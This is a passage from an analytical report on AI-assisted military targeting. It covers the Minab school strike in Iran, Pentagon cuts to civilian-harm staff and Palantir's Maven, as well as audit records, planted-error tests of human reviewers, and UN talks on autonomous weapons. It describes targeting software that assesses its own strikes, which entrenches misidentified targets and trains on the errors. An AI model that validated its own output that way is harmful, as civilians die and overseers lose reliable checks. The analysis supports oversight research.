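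Assessment often falls behind the bombing. The Pentagon concluded after the 1991 Gulf War that its damage assessment had been slow and inadequate, because the pace and scale of the operation had overwhelmed an improvised process. Faster targeting gives analysts more strikes to assess. American forces struck 340 targets a day in Iran, and spending half an hour on each would take 170 hours of work a day, or more than 20 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that, to save time, staff stopped doing the usual post-strike check when the targets were junior militants marked by Lavender.

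If the target survives, staff may recommend another attack. That is a new use of force, and the situation at the site may have changed. Rescuers may have arrived, and fighters who are wounded and out of action gain legal protection. ProPublica describes a follow-up strike on an alleged drug boat that killed survivors of the first strike. Legal experts have said such strikes could violate the law of war.

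Staff also learn little from a damage assessment about whether the target was right. At Minab the missiles hit the building on the target list, so the strike was a success judged by physical damage alone. To learn who was inside, staff need a separate assessment of civilian harm, which draws on hospitals, families, local news and photographs taken on the ground.

### How findings limit later strikes

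The most direct correction is to fix the database entry that led to the mistake and look for others with the same fault. Commanders can also withdraw a method, as the US Air Force did in 2003 when it barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission. Or they can add a safeguard, as the military did after Kunduz when it decided to load no-strike lists into aircraft.

Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of the Joint Special Operations Command, ordered thorough reviews of strikes that had mistakenly killed civilians and used the findings to require changes, according to notes by Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm who considered Bradley a model commander. Bradley later defended the second strike on the boat, so good reviews of past mistakes don't guarantee restraint in a new campaign.

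Commanders must first accept that something went wrong. Bryant told ProPublica that every command's first reaction is to deny having killed civilians. Researchers at Rand, a think tank close to the Pentagon, found that military leaders in the battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa too often dismissed reports of civilian casualties and too rarely learned from strikes that went wrong. In such cases commanders don't act on the damage assessment, even if the people doing it have good information.

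### What followed the Minab strike

The Minab strike resulted from an outdated database entry. Staff finished the first two phases within a week of the strike, and sources told CNN's Cohen that the results indicated the United States was responsible. On 7 March, a week after the strike, President Trump told reporters without evidence that Iran had carried it out.

By early July nobody had ordered phase three. Cohen's sources said commanders almost always order it immediately after a noteworthy strike. The Pentagon had instead announced a separate investigation in March, under a general from outside Central Command. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Central Command let only a handful of officers see the findings from those interviews. Commanders still ordering strikes on Iran could have used those findings to avoid similar mistakes.

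A US official told Cohen that the Pentagon intended the investigation to replace phase three. The official said the two could not happen at the same time, because the case needed an investigator independent of Central Command and of every agency that might have had a role in the strike. One of Cohen's sources replied that both could have gone ahead, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency's review could have served as evidence.

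The official has a point about independence, because the agency may have been responsible for the stale entry and would then have been reviewing its own work. But the Pentagon could have asked someone else to check that review or carry it out. The two procedures also serve different purposes. An inquiry into fault can take months because it has to be fair to the people it may blame, but a commander choosing the next day's targets needs to know that night which other entries might be wrong. The US Air Force handles this problem after a crash by keeping its safety investigation separate from the one that may be used to assign blame.

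Central Command also became involved in the investigation. The general submitted findings to the command in April, and the official blamed the later delay on a need to look further into failures that went back years.

One of Cohen's sources thought the Pentagon was trying to limit the damage to itself. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency had carried out a phase three assessment of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites without being asked. Its findings contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The White House and Hegseth were furious when the findings became public, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. Nobody has shown that this episode is why phase three did not happen after Minab, but it gives analysts a reason to avoid unwelcome findings and commanders a reason not to ask for them.

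Palantir made at least one correction, adding a function to Maven that flags inconsistent intelligence. Assigning responsibility has been slower. The journalist Jeremy Scahill said in an October NPR interview, which appears in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), that the United States had announced no compensation for the families. After the Kunduz strike, the Obama administration apologised and offered $6,000 to the families of the dead.

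The Straits Times reports that the House committee's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report of its investigation within 30 days of completing it. According to officials, the report had been all but complete for several months by October, but the Pentagon was still saying publicly that the investigation was ongoing. A fixed date would work better, because a deadline that runs from completion lets the Pentagon decide when the 30 days start.

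### The rise and reduction of the civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon had recently built an organisation for this kind of review. Airwars estimated in 2021 that American operations in seven countries had killed more than 20,000 civilians over nearly two decades. Congress told the Pentagon in 2018 to write a policy on civilian harm, according to Just Security. Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, ordered a more ambitious plan after the Kabul drone strike of 2021 and a New York Times investigation of other airstrikes.

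The plan, published in August 2022, listed 133 actions under 11 objectives, to be finished by the end of September 2025. Before an attack, the programme's 200 or so staff were to map where civilians lived. Afterwards, they were to assess or investigate reports of civilian deaths and put the lessons into training.

An evaluation by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026), dated 13 May, found that the Pentagon had made real progress up to February 2025. It had issued a department-wide policy, opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and mostly completed six or seven of the objectives (the evaluation gives both figures), but it had not fully achieved any objective by the deadline.

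Some of the trouble began before the second Trump administration. Offices struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for each action. Starting in October 2025, a new database was supposed to collect reports of civilian harm in a standard form. The inspector general describes it as on schedule in one place, but elsewhere reports that users who tested it found it unusable.

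In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army separately proposed closing the Center or cutting it sharply. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the department acted as if he had approved the cuts. The Army stopped paying for the database and for instructors in red-teaming, in which independent staff challenge a plan's assumptions. One command had given up most of its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. The Pentagon also asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center to exist.

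The Center went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). ProPublica puts the January figure at roughly 30, perhaps because Turse's count includes contractors. Former staff put the loss across the whole programme at about 90%.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon might not be complying with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have and follow. Elbridge Colby, the policy chief, replied that the department does comply with the law, because it has named a responsible official and the Center still has full-time staff. He declined to write a plan to ensure compliance. The inspector general answered that the law requires that official to oversee specific work, including investigating allegations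 and sharing lessons. The inspector general's reading is better, because under Colby's the Pentagon could satisfy the law by filling one post, even if nobody did the work.

The Intercept (2026) reported in May that Bryant called the evaluation a "whitewash" that played down the damage. The Intercept (2026) reported in August that Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other Democratic lawmakers had written to Hegseth in July, saying the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to meet its legal duties.

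On the day the evaluation came out, the top American commander in the war with Iran said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The abandoned database could have helped. The Pentagon can still confirm some deaths. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon later acknowledged that its operations had killed 153 civilians in 2025. That count excluded the boat strikes.

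The number of lives the programme would have saved is harder to estimate. Former officials told ProPublica that it would almost certainly have reduced deaths, while opponents thought extra oversight might make commanders hesitate. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office urged the Pentagon to set performance goals and measures for the plan, partly because some officials did not know what would count as improvement. The Pentagon refused, so neither side has good figures. But officials at the Joint Staff and the regional commands, who have no obvious interest in restraint for its own sake, told the inspector general that the cuts also endanger American troops and missions. A strike on the wrong building wastes a missile and leaves staff to deal with the consequences.

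### AI tools for the remaining staff

While the Center was losing staff, it was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm. Such a tool could protect civilians better than an overworked office does. It could translate local news, match a family's report to a strike by time and place, and link separate allegations about the same building. Nine people with good software might handle more routine reports than 40 people without it.

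But an assistant can only search records that somebody has collected, and the Pentagon dropped the database that would have held them in a standard format. The Center's remaining staff also may not investigate major incidents such as Minab, defence officials told Turse. Faster assessments won't help with the most serious cases if those cases never reach the assessors. Even before the cuts, the Joint Staff had not issued a standard list of questions for these assessments, so it is unclear how a commander could judge the software's work.

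### When software assesses the strikes it proposed

Using the same software to propose targets and assess the damage is also dangerous, because the software can repeat its original mistake. Suppose it lists a school as a naval building. After the strike, it compares new pictures with old ones, finds the roof gone, and records that a naval building was destroyed. The original mistake now looks better supported, because the record shows a successful attack on a military site. If the building is still standing, the software could classify rescuers and parents gathering outside as renewed activity at a naval base, and might recommend another strike.

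Staff could not detect misidentified targets from the success rate. Suppose forces attack 1,000 sites, including 50 civilian sites that staff have misidentified as military, and destroy 90% of each kind. The software records 900 successes, of which 45 are mistakes. It also proposes attacking the 100 surviving sites again, including five civilian ones. If developers use the 900 successes to train the next version, one example in 20 will train it to repeat the error. Independent analysts who caught 80% of the mistakes would remove 36 of the 45, leaving nine among 864 examples, or about 1%.

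It is unclear whether any military lets software complete this loop without people. Maven lets users handle every step from selecting an object to watching the strike in one program, which is convenient but makes it easy to carry a wrong label through every step. Using a second program for the damage assessment would help only if it did not take its label from the same database. Someone has to check what the building was, as well as whether it was destroyed, using evidence that was not used to select it.

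### Records for reconstructing a recommendation

When software helped to choose a target, investigators need to know what it recommended and why people accepted it. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. A record containing only the officer's approval would not help anyone find out whether they were right. Investigators would need at least the following:

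1. The version of the software and its settings, including confidence thresholds and any instructions to a language model.
2. The data it used, as they stood at the time, with their dates, sources and warnings.
3. Everything it produced, including lower-ranked options and candidates that fell just below the threshold.
4. What each person saw on screen, what they opened and how long they spent on it.
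5. Who approved, changed or rejected the recommendation, and their reasons.
6. The later assessments of damage and civilian harm, linked to the original recommendation.

The software has to save most of this as it runs. Once somebody corrects a database entry, investigators can't see the old one unless the system kept a copy. They also can't rely on running a language model again, because it may give a different answer to the same question. If they ask it to explain its earlier choice, it will generate new text that may sound plausible but is not evidence of what happened. For an AI agent, the record must also include each search it made and each tool it used.

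Such records would show who approved the Minab target, whether the warning about old data appeared on that person's screen, and whether anyone opened the satellite picture. The answers to these questions still depend on anonymous officials.

At 100 megabytes per target, the records for 1,000 strikes would fit on an ordinary laptop, so storage is not a serious obstacle. Secrecy is a stronger objection, since an enemy who stole the records would learn how American forces choose targets. Officers might also write less candidly if they expected investigators to read their reasons. The Pentagon could encrypt the records and limit access, but an office outside the command that ordered the strike should hold a copy, so that the command cannot block an investigation by withholding its own.

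The records would be useful long before any inquiry finished. The day after Minab, staff could have searched them for every target still awaiting attack whose latest image was as old as the one of the school. They could then have suspended those strikes until someone had checked the targets again.

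## Testing whether a human check works, and where to put it

Records of past recommendations help explain a bad strike afterwards, but a commander also needs to know beforehand whether the people who review targets would stop one. Oliverio reports that the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn said at a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". An auditor can test for control by measuring how far a check meets the five conditions: information, time, authority, willingness to refuse, and a refusal that changes what happens.

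### What an auditor can measure

| Measure | Condition | How a good figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per decision | Time | An average can hide hundreds of ten-second approvals |
| How often reviewers open the original images and reports | Information | They may open a file without studying it, or open five copies of one report |
| Rate of refusal, with reasons | Authority, willingness | Many refusals may concern fuel or weather |
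| Planted errors caught | Information, time and willingness together | Testers plant only the errors they can think of |
| Later careers of people who refused | Willingness | People too afraid to refuse don't appear in the figures |
| What became of refused targets | Authority, effect of a refusal | Another unit may strike the same site under a new file number |

The refusal rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a low rate may mean that the targets were good or that the reviewers approved everything. Suppose reviewers rightly refuse 10 targets out of 1,000. The refusal rate is 1% whether the list contained 12 bad targets, of which they missed two, or 100, of which they missed 90.

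A second team can tell these cases apart by re-examining a random sample of approved targets. In a sample of 200, it should find at most one bad target in the first case and about 18 in the second. The reasons recorded for refusals also help. If every refusal in a month concerns fuel or weather, the reviewers are checking the flight plan but not the target.

Planted errors provide the most direct evidence of whether a human check works. Airports already test screeners by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. Testers could give reviewers a file that labels a clinic as a barracks and count how many object. The file would need a lock so that nobody could send it to a weapon.

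The test also has to run at a realistic pace. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that assessors should ask whether targeting software is fit for purpose in the conditions where forces use it. Reviewers who catch every planted error when work is slow may miss half during an offensive. Small tests give only weak evidence. If reviewers catch all 30 planted errors, testers can be 95% confident only that the true miss rate is below about 10%.

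Testers should examine the software's recommendations in the same way. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that statistical AI can produce a very different output after a small change in its input. Testers could darken a picture slightly and see whether the recommendation changes, because reviewers need to know which recommendations are that fragile.

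### Minutes per target

Suppose 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts must review 1,000 targets in a day. They have 14,400 minutes between them, or 14.4 minutes per target. If each target needs three reviews, each review gets 4.8 minutes. An hour of breaks per shift reduces these figures to 13.2 and 4.4 minutes. A ten-minute internet search, which might have identified the school at Minab, would fit into a review if each target had only one, but not if each had three.

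Reviewing targets is hardest on the first day of a war. American forces struck about 340 targets a day on average in Iran, and at that pace the same 20 people would have 42 minutes for each. Commanders can therefore allow more time to review each target by adding reviewers or by attacking fewer places at once.

They could also use some of the time that software saves. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, says that work which took 50 people two weeks now takes one person four hours, according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. If those 50 people worked 40-hour weeks, the software has reduced 4,000 hours of work to four. Sankar has an interest in giving a large number, but if his is even roughly right, 1% of the saved time would give a force about 40 hours for checking.

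### Checks that share a database

Suppose, again as an illustration, that three people check every target and each misses 10% of the bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of bad targets get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if 5% of bad targets share a fault that defeats every check, such as a wrong database entry, about 5.1% get through. The general formula for three checks is

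c + (1 − c)m³

where c is the share of bad targets with such a common fault, and m is the chance that each check misses one of the others.

| Arrangement | Bad targets that get through |
|---|---|
| One check | 14.5% |
| Two checks | 6.0% |
| Three checks | 5.1% |
| Four checks | 5.0% |
| Three checks, one of which uses an outside source and catches half the common faults | 2.6% |

A second review of a target's file is well worth having, but a fourth is almost useless. After two or three reviews, a commander with another reviewer available should give that person a different source of evidence, such as a new photograph, instead of the same file.

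The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a real case of a shared fault. In *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*, Tenet (1999) told Congress that database shortcomings and procedural errors had hidden both the mistake in locating the intended target and the embassy's correct location. A week after the bombing, the CIA (1999) told its staff that the Pentagon's extensive process for validating, checking and approving targets had not caught the original mistake.

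Nobody has published a value of c for any military. An auditor could estimate it by planting errors in a test copy of the database and counting how many get past every reviewer.

### Where to spend scarce time

Many proposals for human control place the human check at the moment of firing. Larry Lewis, who studies civilian harm at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, thinks this is often the wrong place. In a 2018 CNA report, he points out that people frequently make mistakes at that moment. In May 2011, for example, American soldiers at an outpost in Kunar, Afghanistan, that had been attacked every day for a week mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men improving a fighting position. The soldiers killed one girl and wounded four.

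Limits set early spare soldiers some of these decisions. From 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, who led the international force in Afghanistan, required more planning before operations. Planners studied normal civilian life in an area so that troops would not mistake it for a threat, and placed snipers in advance so that troops under fire would need bombs less. Lewis found that civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to missions or to the force's own troops.

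A limit can fail when the people who write it do not foresee a situation. McChrystal's 2009 order told commanders to restrict air strikes on residential compounds. They took more care over compounds but kept bombing outdoor gatherings until new guidance covered those too. Under another rule, forces stopped firing warning shots because a few had hurt civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) explain in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* that this removed one of the few ways to warn drivers, and civilian harm rose overall.

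Validation is the best place to catch a false description of a fixed building, because reviewers usually have time to find other evidence. It is much weaker for a target that appears without notice. It also can't protect people who arrive after the review, and it fails if every reviewer reads the same database.

A final veto lets someone act on the latest view of the situation. In 2010 Houston Cantwell was flying an F-16 over Afghanistan when a convoy he was escorting came under fire from a town. He and his wingman could lawfully have bombed the firing positions, but they held off because they feared for the people in nearby houses and saw that the fire was doing little damage. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the positions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*.

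The veto fails when the person holding it lacks information that others have. In February 2010 a drone crew watched vehicles in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours. Analysts told the crew that the group included children, but the troops on the ground who had to decide whether to attack never heard this. Helicopters attacked the vehicles, and the pilots stopped when they saw people running in brightly coloured clothes, which suggested they were women. By then there were 23 civilian casualties.

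Random deep review means examining a few targets thoroughly, with nobody knowing in advance which ones. Its main value is to measure how well the other checks work and to discourage people from cutting corners. Lawfare's *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (2022) draws on New York Times reports that forces fighting Islamic State had routinely bypassed the normal targeting process, and proposes audits after strikes to deter this. Reviews before a strike could have the same effect.

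The 20 reviewers in the illustration could spend two hours on each of 30 targets chosen at random from the 1,000, which would take a quarter of their time. If 5% of the targets were bad, they would have a nearly 80% chance of drawing at least one and learning that something was wrong. But if the only bad target was a school, their chance of drawing it would be 3%. Random review is therefore good at finding widespread faults but does little to protect any particular building.

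The best way to divide time among human checks depends on the targets. For fixed buildings, most of that time should go to validation with outside evidence. For vehicles, or places where people come and go, a force needs strict early limits and someone with a live view who holds a final veto. A small share of time should go to random review even on busy days, because the other checks are most likely to fail then.

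### Slowing down on purpose

Lewis and Ilachinski recommend "tactical patience", which means taking extra time to confirm a target when nothing forces an immediate attack. In one of their examples, a helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road that troops often used and thought they were planting a bomb. There was no urgent need to fire, so the crew moved to see them from another angle and found that they were children.

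Forces can also write delay into their procedures. The Cove describes an imaginary Australian commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's software. It proposes a second approver for high-risk cases, with a fixed maximum delay, and five questions for the military lawyer to ask. These include whether the evidence identifies a lawful target without relying on the AI, and what the lawyer would ask with ten more seconds.

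In that scenario the lawyer has only 30 seconds to give advice, or six seconds per question. The script can work only if staff have prepared most of the answers beforehand. If they haven't, the lawyer needs the power to suspend the time limit.

The Cove would also flag recommendations based on doubtful data, but a flag would only change the paperwork and the later review, without stopping the strike. The warnings about old intelligence before Minab did not stop the strike there either. A flag would be more useful if it held the target until a named person cleared it.

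Commanders could require a second source for every target that isn't about to move. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* argues that such checks are feasible, because journalists identified the school from public information alone. The second source must not draw on the same database as the first.

Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes a more drastic delay. After credible evidence of grave civilian harm, Congress would suspend the targeting system in comparable missions until an independent review is complete. This would give commanders a strong reason to finish investigations quickly. But if the fault lies in a database, people working without the software will repeat the error. Suspending strikes on every target whose records have a similar weakness, such as old photographs, would address the cause more directly.

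### Larry Lewis's case for protective AI

Lewis argues that public debate concentrates on how to stop military AI from harming civilians and neglects how AI could protect them. His evidence comes mainly from people's mistakes. CNA has studied about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. In Afghanistan, the American military had assumed that civilians died because they were near a genuine target. In about half the cases, troops had attacked the civilians themselves after mistaking them for the enemy, which more accurate bombs would not prevent.

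The military's early attempts to reduce civilian harm, between 2006 and 2008, failed because they relied on a wrong assumption. International forces then began recording incidents and changed their tactics based on what analysts found. Harm fell by 20% within a year and kept falling. When the monthly figures worsened in January 2011, CNA alerted the headquarters, which changed its operations, and the figures improved again. By contrast, harm rose over time in the battles for Mosul and Raqqa, where no such monitoring guided operations, according to CNA's *From Aspiration to Action* (2024).

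Lewis and Ilachinski think AI could help with several well-defined causes of harm. They suggest starting with four kinds of alert:

1. Someone has moved into the target area.
2. The scene has changed since staff estimated the collateral damage, for example because more cars are parked outside.
3. The vehicle on the screen is no longer the one that operators were following.
4. A building carries a protective symbol, such as a red cross.

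They apply the idea to the Kabul strike of 2021. An alert about people near the car and an automatic pause might have given the team time to look again. The American military had a process for linking people to suspicious places but none for linking them to innocent ones. A map of civilian sites might have shown that one of the driver's stops was an aid organisation's office.

The account of where AI could help is convincing, but it doesn't show that AI has helped. The improvement in Afghanistan came from people who recorded their mistakes and changed their tactics. Other changes in the war may have contributed, though the rate of harm per operation also fell where CNA could measure it. Mosul and Raqqa are an imperfect comparison because they were battles for large cities. Lewis and Ilachinski also admit that they know of no military that is buying tools to protect civilians.

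The available record of AI in use is discouraging. Airwars counted 64 strikes attributed to American forces in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived and 153 in the two years after. Known civilian deaths rose from at least 25 to at least 79, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026). Deaths per strike rose from about 0.4 to 0.5. Other changes at the time could explain these increases, and the military was using Maven to find targets, so the figures do not test Lewis's proposal.

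### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

Palantir now sells something closer to Lewis's idea. The functions it added to Maven after Minab check for anything that would disqualify a target, according to the Los Angeles Times. Sankar says the new AI "double checks more of the work" outside the part of the process that Palantir controls.

The company was demonstrating related tools in June 2025, eight months before Minab. One requires staff to search the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. The search always includes the no-strike list, and commanders can add other data and set the radius. Another tool uses AI to look for signs of civilians in news reports, aid workers' documents and social media, which together contain more material than staff could read in time. It is unclear whether anyone ran such a search on the Minab site.

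Software of this kind can direct people's attention to the targets that most need it. Suppose a list of 1,000 contains 20 bad targets, and the software flags 80% of those and 5% of the good ones. It would flag 65 targets, 16 of them bad. Reviewers could spend half an hour on each flagged target in about 33 hours, or roughly three of the 20 reviewers' shifts. It makes sense to let this software raise many false alarms, because a mistaken flag takes some of a reviewer's time, while a mistaken recommendation to strike can kill people.

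People may treat an unflagged target as cleared. Four of the 20 bad targets would have no flag, and they might get less scrutiny than before. The software also needs sources other than the targeting database. *Just Security* suggests using AI to keep no-strike lists up to date, which would help more because every other check relies on those lists.

A force might also use the software to justify employing fewer people. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports that a defence official called Maven a "better layer of protection" for civilians after the Pentagon had cut most of its civilian-protection staff. Someone still has to investigate what the software flags. The Pentagon could test the official's claim by planting errors and comparing how well the software alone, the staff alone and both together catch them, but it has published no such test.

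### The case for speed

Delay can lead to deaths. David Deptula, who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that every bomb then needed approval from the general in charge of Central Command. He asked how many people died because the United States let Mullah Omar escape. In 2015, planners told him, approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. Much of that delay came from a demand for complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. A check that takes an hour would avoid most of the harm Deptula describes, and better software could shorten the check.

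An adversary may not wait either. Lyngaas notes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (2026) that the side that gets through John Boyd's decision loop faster has an advantage. A missile launcher that survives for ten minutes can fire at a city or a ship. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper critical of autonomous weapons, accepts that there is a serious case for AI that works faster than any human team can, but warns that such software behaves unpredictably in conditions unlike its training. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, says the Pentagon's present approach is to "sprint as fast as we can with scissors".

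Speed matters much more for targets that can move or shoot than for a building that has stood in the same place for ten years. A force can let crews fire quickly at missile launchers and still require a second source for every fixed site. The extra hour needed to get that source may sometimes let people or equipment leave a building, so commanders should be able to waive the rule if they record why.

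Deptula's strongest example is a war with China, in which American forces might strike tens of thousands of targets a day. He thinks tools for protecting civilians would be irrelevant against an invasion fleet or a general in a deep bunker, and for ships at sea he is largely right. But he also mentions cutting the routes between Beijing and a regional headquarters, and roads and railways run through towns, where strikes could harm civilians. At 10,000 targets a day, the 20 reviewers in the illustration would have less than a minute and a half for each. Restoring the 14.4 minutes would take 200 reviewers, who would cost little compared with 10,000 missiles.

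The last objection is that people make mistakes too. Former officials made this point about Minab in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), Crootof blames a badly designed process. She adds that in special operations, the share of successful missions rose as the rate of civilian harm fell, so better checks need not make a force less effective.

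A human reviewer can be useful without being more accurate than the software. One who misses half of the mistaken targets still halves the number that get through, as long as the reviewer and the software miss them for different reasons and analysts don't become careless because someone else will check. The reviewer must also not refuse so many valid targets that the harm outweighs the benefit. If a reviewer catches almost none of the errors planted as a test, the force should find out which of the five conditions is failing, then fix it or move the reviewer to a point in the chain where they can catch errors.

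## Laws and agreements that require human judgement

No treaty requires a person to approve each attack or to spend a minimum amount of time on the decision. The law of war places its duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. The diplomats who wrote it assumed that people would make the judgements it requires, so they wrote little about how to make them.

| Stage | What existing rules require | What they leave open |
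|---|---|---|
| Weapon approval | A legal review, under Article 36 or national policy | How to test software, and whether tools that only recommend targets need a review |
| Decision to fight | A lawful ground, such as self-defence | Whether leaders may rely on a model's advice |
| Rules of engagement | Orders consistent with the law of war | How senior the person approving a strike must be |
| Target nomination | No separate duty | Who sets the thresholds and rankings |
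| Validation | Everything feasible to verify the target | How many sources, and how recent |
| Strike approval | A judgement that expected civilian harm is not excessive | What the commander must read first |
| Execution | Calling off an attack once it is clearly unlawful | Whether anyone must be able to see the target and intervene |
| Assessment | Investigating possible war crimes | Whether to record what software recommended |

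Nomination, where much decision-support software is used, is the least regulated stage. Blanchard and Bruun point out that even at the later stages, it is unsettled how far a commander may rely on software to meet a legal duty.

### Three formulas and one drone

Governments and campaigners have each tried to fill these gaps with a phrase. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 uses "appropriate levels of human judgment." Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision, began calling in 2013 for "meaningful human control" over each individual attack. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, has adopted the group's phrase. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that without such control nobody can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon, and that users need to understand how the weapon works.

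"Context-appropriate human judgement and control" was the compromise in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the talks' group of governmental experts, describes it in the most detail. Under this draft, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and make sure they can deactivate the weapon in time. The weapon should also not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention.

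Suppose an army sends a drone to search 100 square kilometres of desert for three hours and attack up to two mobile air-defence launchers. An officer sets those limits, but nobody sees a launcher before the drone dives on it.

The Pentagon's formula would allow this once senior officials had approved the weapon, because the officer can exercise judgement by setting the limits. The December draft prohibits attacks whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, so whether it would allow this depends on the place. The officer can anticipate what the drone will do in an empty desert, but in a town a launcher might be parked beside a clinic.

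Supporters of meaningful human control might disagree about the drone. A strict reading of the formula that requires control over each individual attack would rule it out, because nobody judges the particular launcher in its surroundings. A News, a Turkish broadcaster, reports that Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that target people or operate without meaningful control, and to restrict the rest. The coalition might therefore accept the desert mission if the officer understood how the drone recognises a launcher. If the drone targeted soldiers instead, the coalition would want it banned, but the other two formulas would not ban it by themselves.

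None of the three clearly settles a more common case, in which an officer takes twenty seconds to approve a target that software recommended. A campaigner could reasonably say that such control is not meaningful, but the campaign has used the phrase mainly for weapons that attack by themselves.

In the last week of the experts' talks, the chair changed the wording from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". The order mattered to several governments, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel had objected that the old order could imply that a person must keep supervising the weapon while it operates. Britain also supported the change. Canada and Greece preferred the old order but could accept the new one. Singapore opposed a related proposal that people remain able to act on their judgement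 throughout the operation, because an air-defence crew may have only seconds to act.

In the same debate, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that existing law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, which does not always mean directly controlling the weapon. This distinction is more useful because it fits the evidence from air defence, where crews exercise most of their judgement beforehand, and gives a commander something definite to work out before launch.

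### Control spread across the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher, argued in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) that people looking for human control should examine the whole targeting process instead of one operator and one weapon. In a planned air strike, a pilot may drop a satellite-guided bomb through cloud onto coordinates that other people supplied, without ever seeing the target. Analysts chose the target, other staff estimated the civilian harm and picked the bomb, and a commander approved the attack. Someone who looked for control only in the cockpit would find very little, even if the military as a whole had chosen the target carefully.

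Some governments have mapped control in this way. Britain's 2018 working paper for the UN talks, *Human Machine Touchpoints*, set out where people exercise control as a weapon is developed and then used in the targeting cycle. Australia's 2019 paper for the same talks described its own "system of control", which runs from legal review and design, through testing, training and limits on use, to evaluation after an attack.

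The idea still has strong support. In the September debate, British diplomats warned that focusing on a single point in a weapon's life would miss important kinds of control. Israel said people can exercise judgement when they design the system, set its operating limits, plan the mission and decide to activate the weapon.

The maps accurately describe how strikes happen and help explain why giving the last operator a button often achieves little. But they also let a government promise human control without giving anyone the power to stop a strike. Bangladesh's delegate worried that indirect control could make human involvement "merely remote or procedural". If eight officials each hold part of the control, each can assume another has done the checking.

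That is close to what happened at Minab. There were people at nearly every stage of the process, but none of them exercised effective control over whether missiles hit the school.

AI agents make the problem worse. Davidovic argues that agents which combine intelligence are incompatible with the UN formula, because they take over interpretation that people are supposed to do using their own judgement. Showing a person at that stage of the map does not restore that human judgement.

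Ekelhof is right about where to look, but the map only lists places where control could exist. For a check to be effective, at least one person on the map must meet all five conditions. If an analyst has the information and a commander has the authority, there is no effective check unless the information reaches the commander.

### The experts' text of September 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the convention's experts adopted a set of "elements" for a possible agreement.

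The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later summarised the text's provisions at a preparatory meeting, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and confirms that the law of war applies. It requires control and human judgement to ensure that the use of such weapons complies with the law applicable in armed conflict, and specifies measures for exercising them. It also requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, and includes measures on responsibility.

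The experts had no mandate to write a treaty, so the text creates no new obligations. A United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye joined the consensus on the stated understanding that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant human control. Other governments may interpret the text more broadly.

The text became weaker in the final week. Two diplomatic sources said that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version dropped references to design and development, ethics, and making weapons predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Losing the reference to predictability matters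 most, because officers need to predict a weapon's behaviour to set sensible limits on it.

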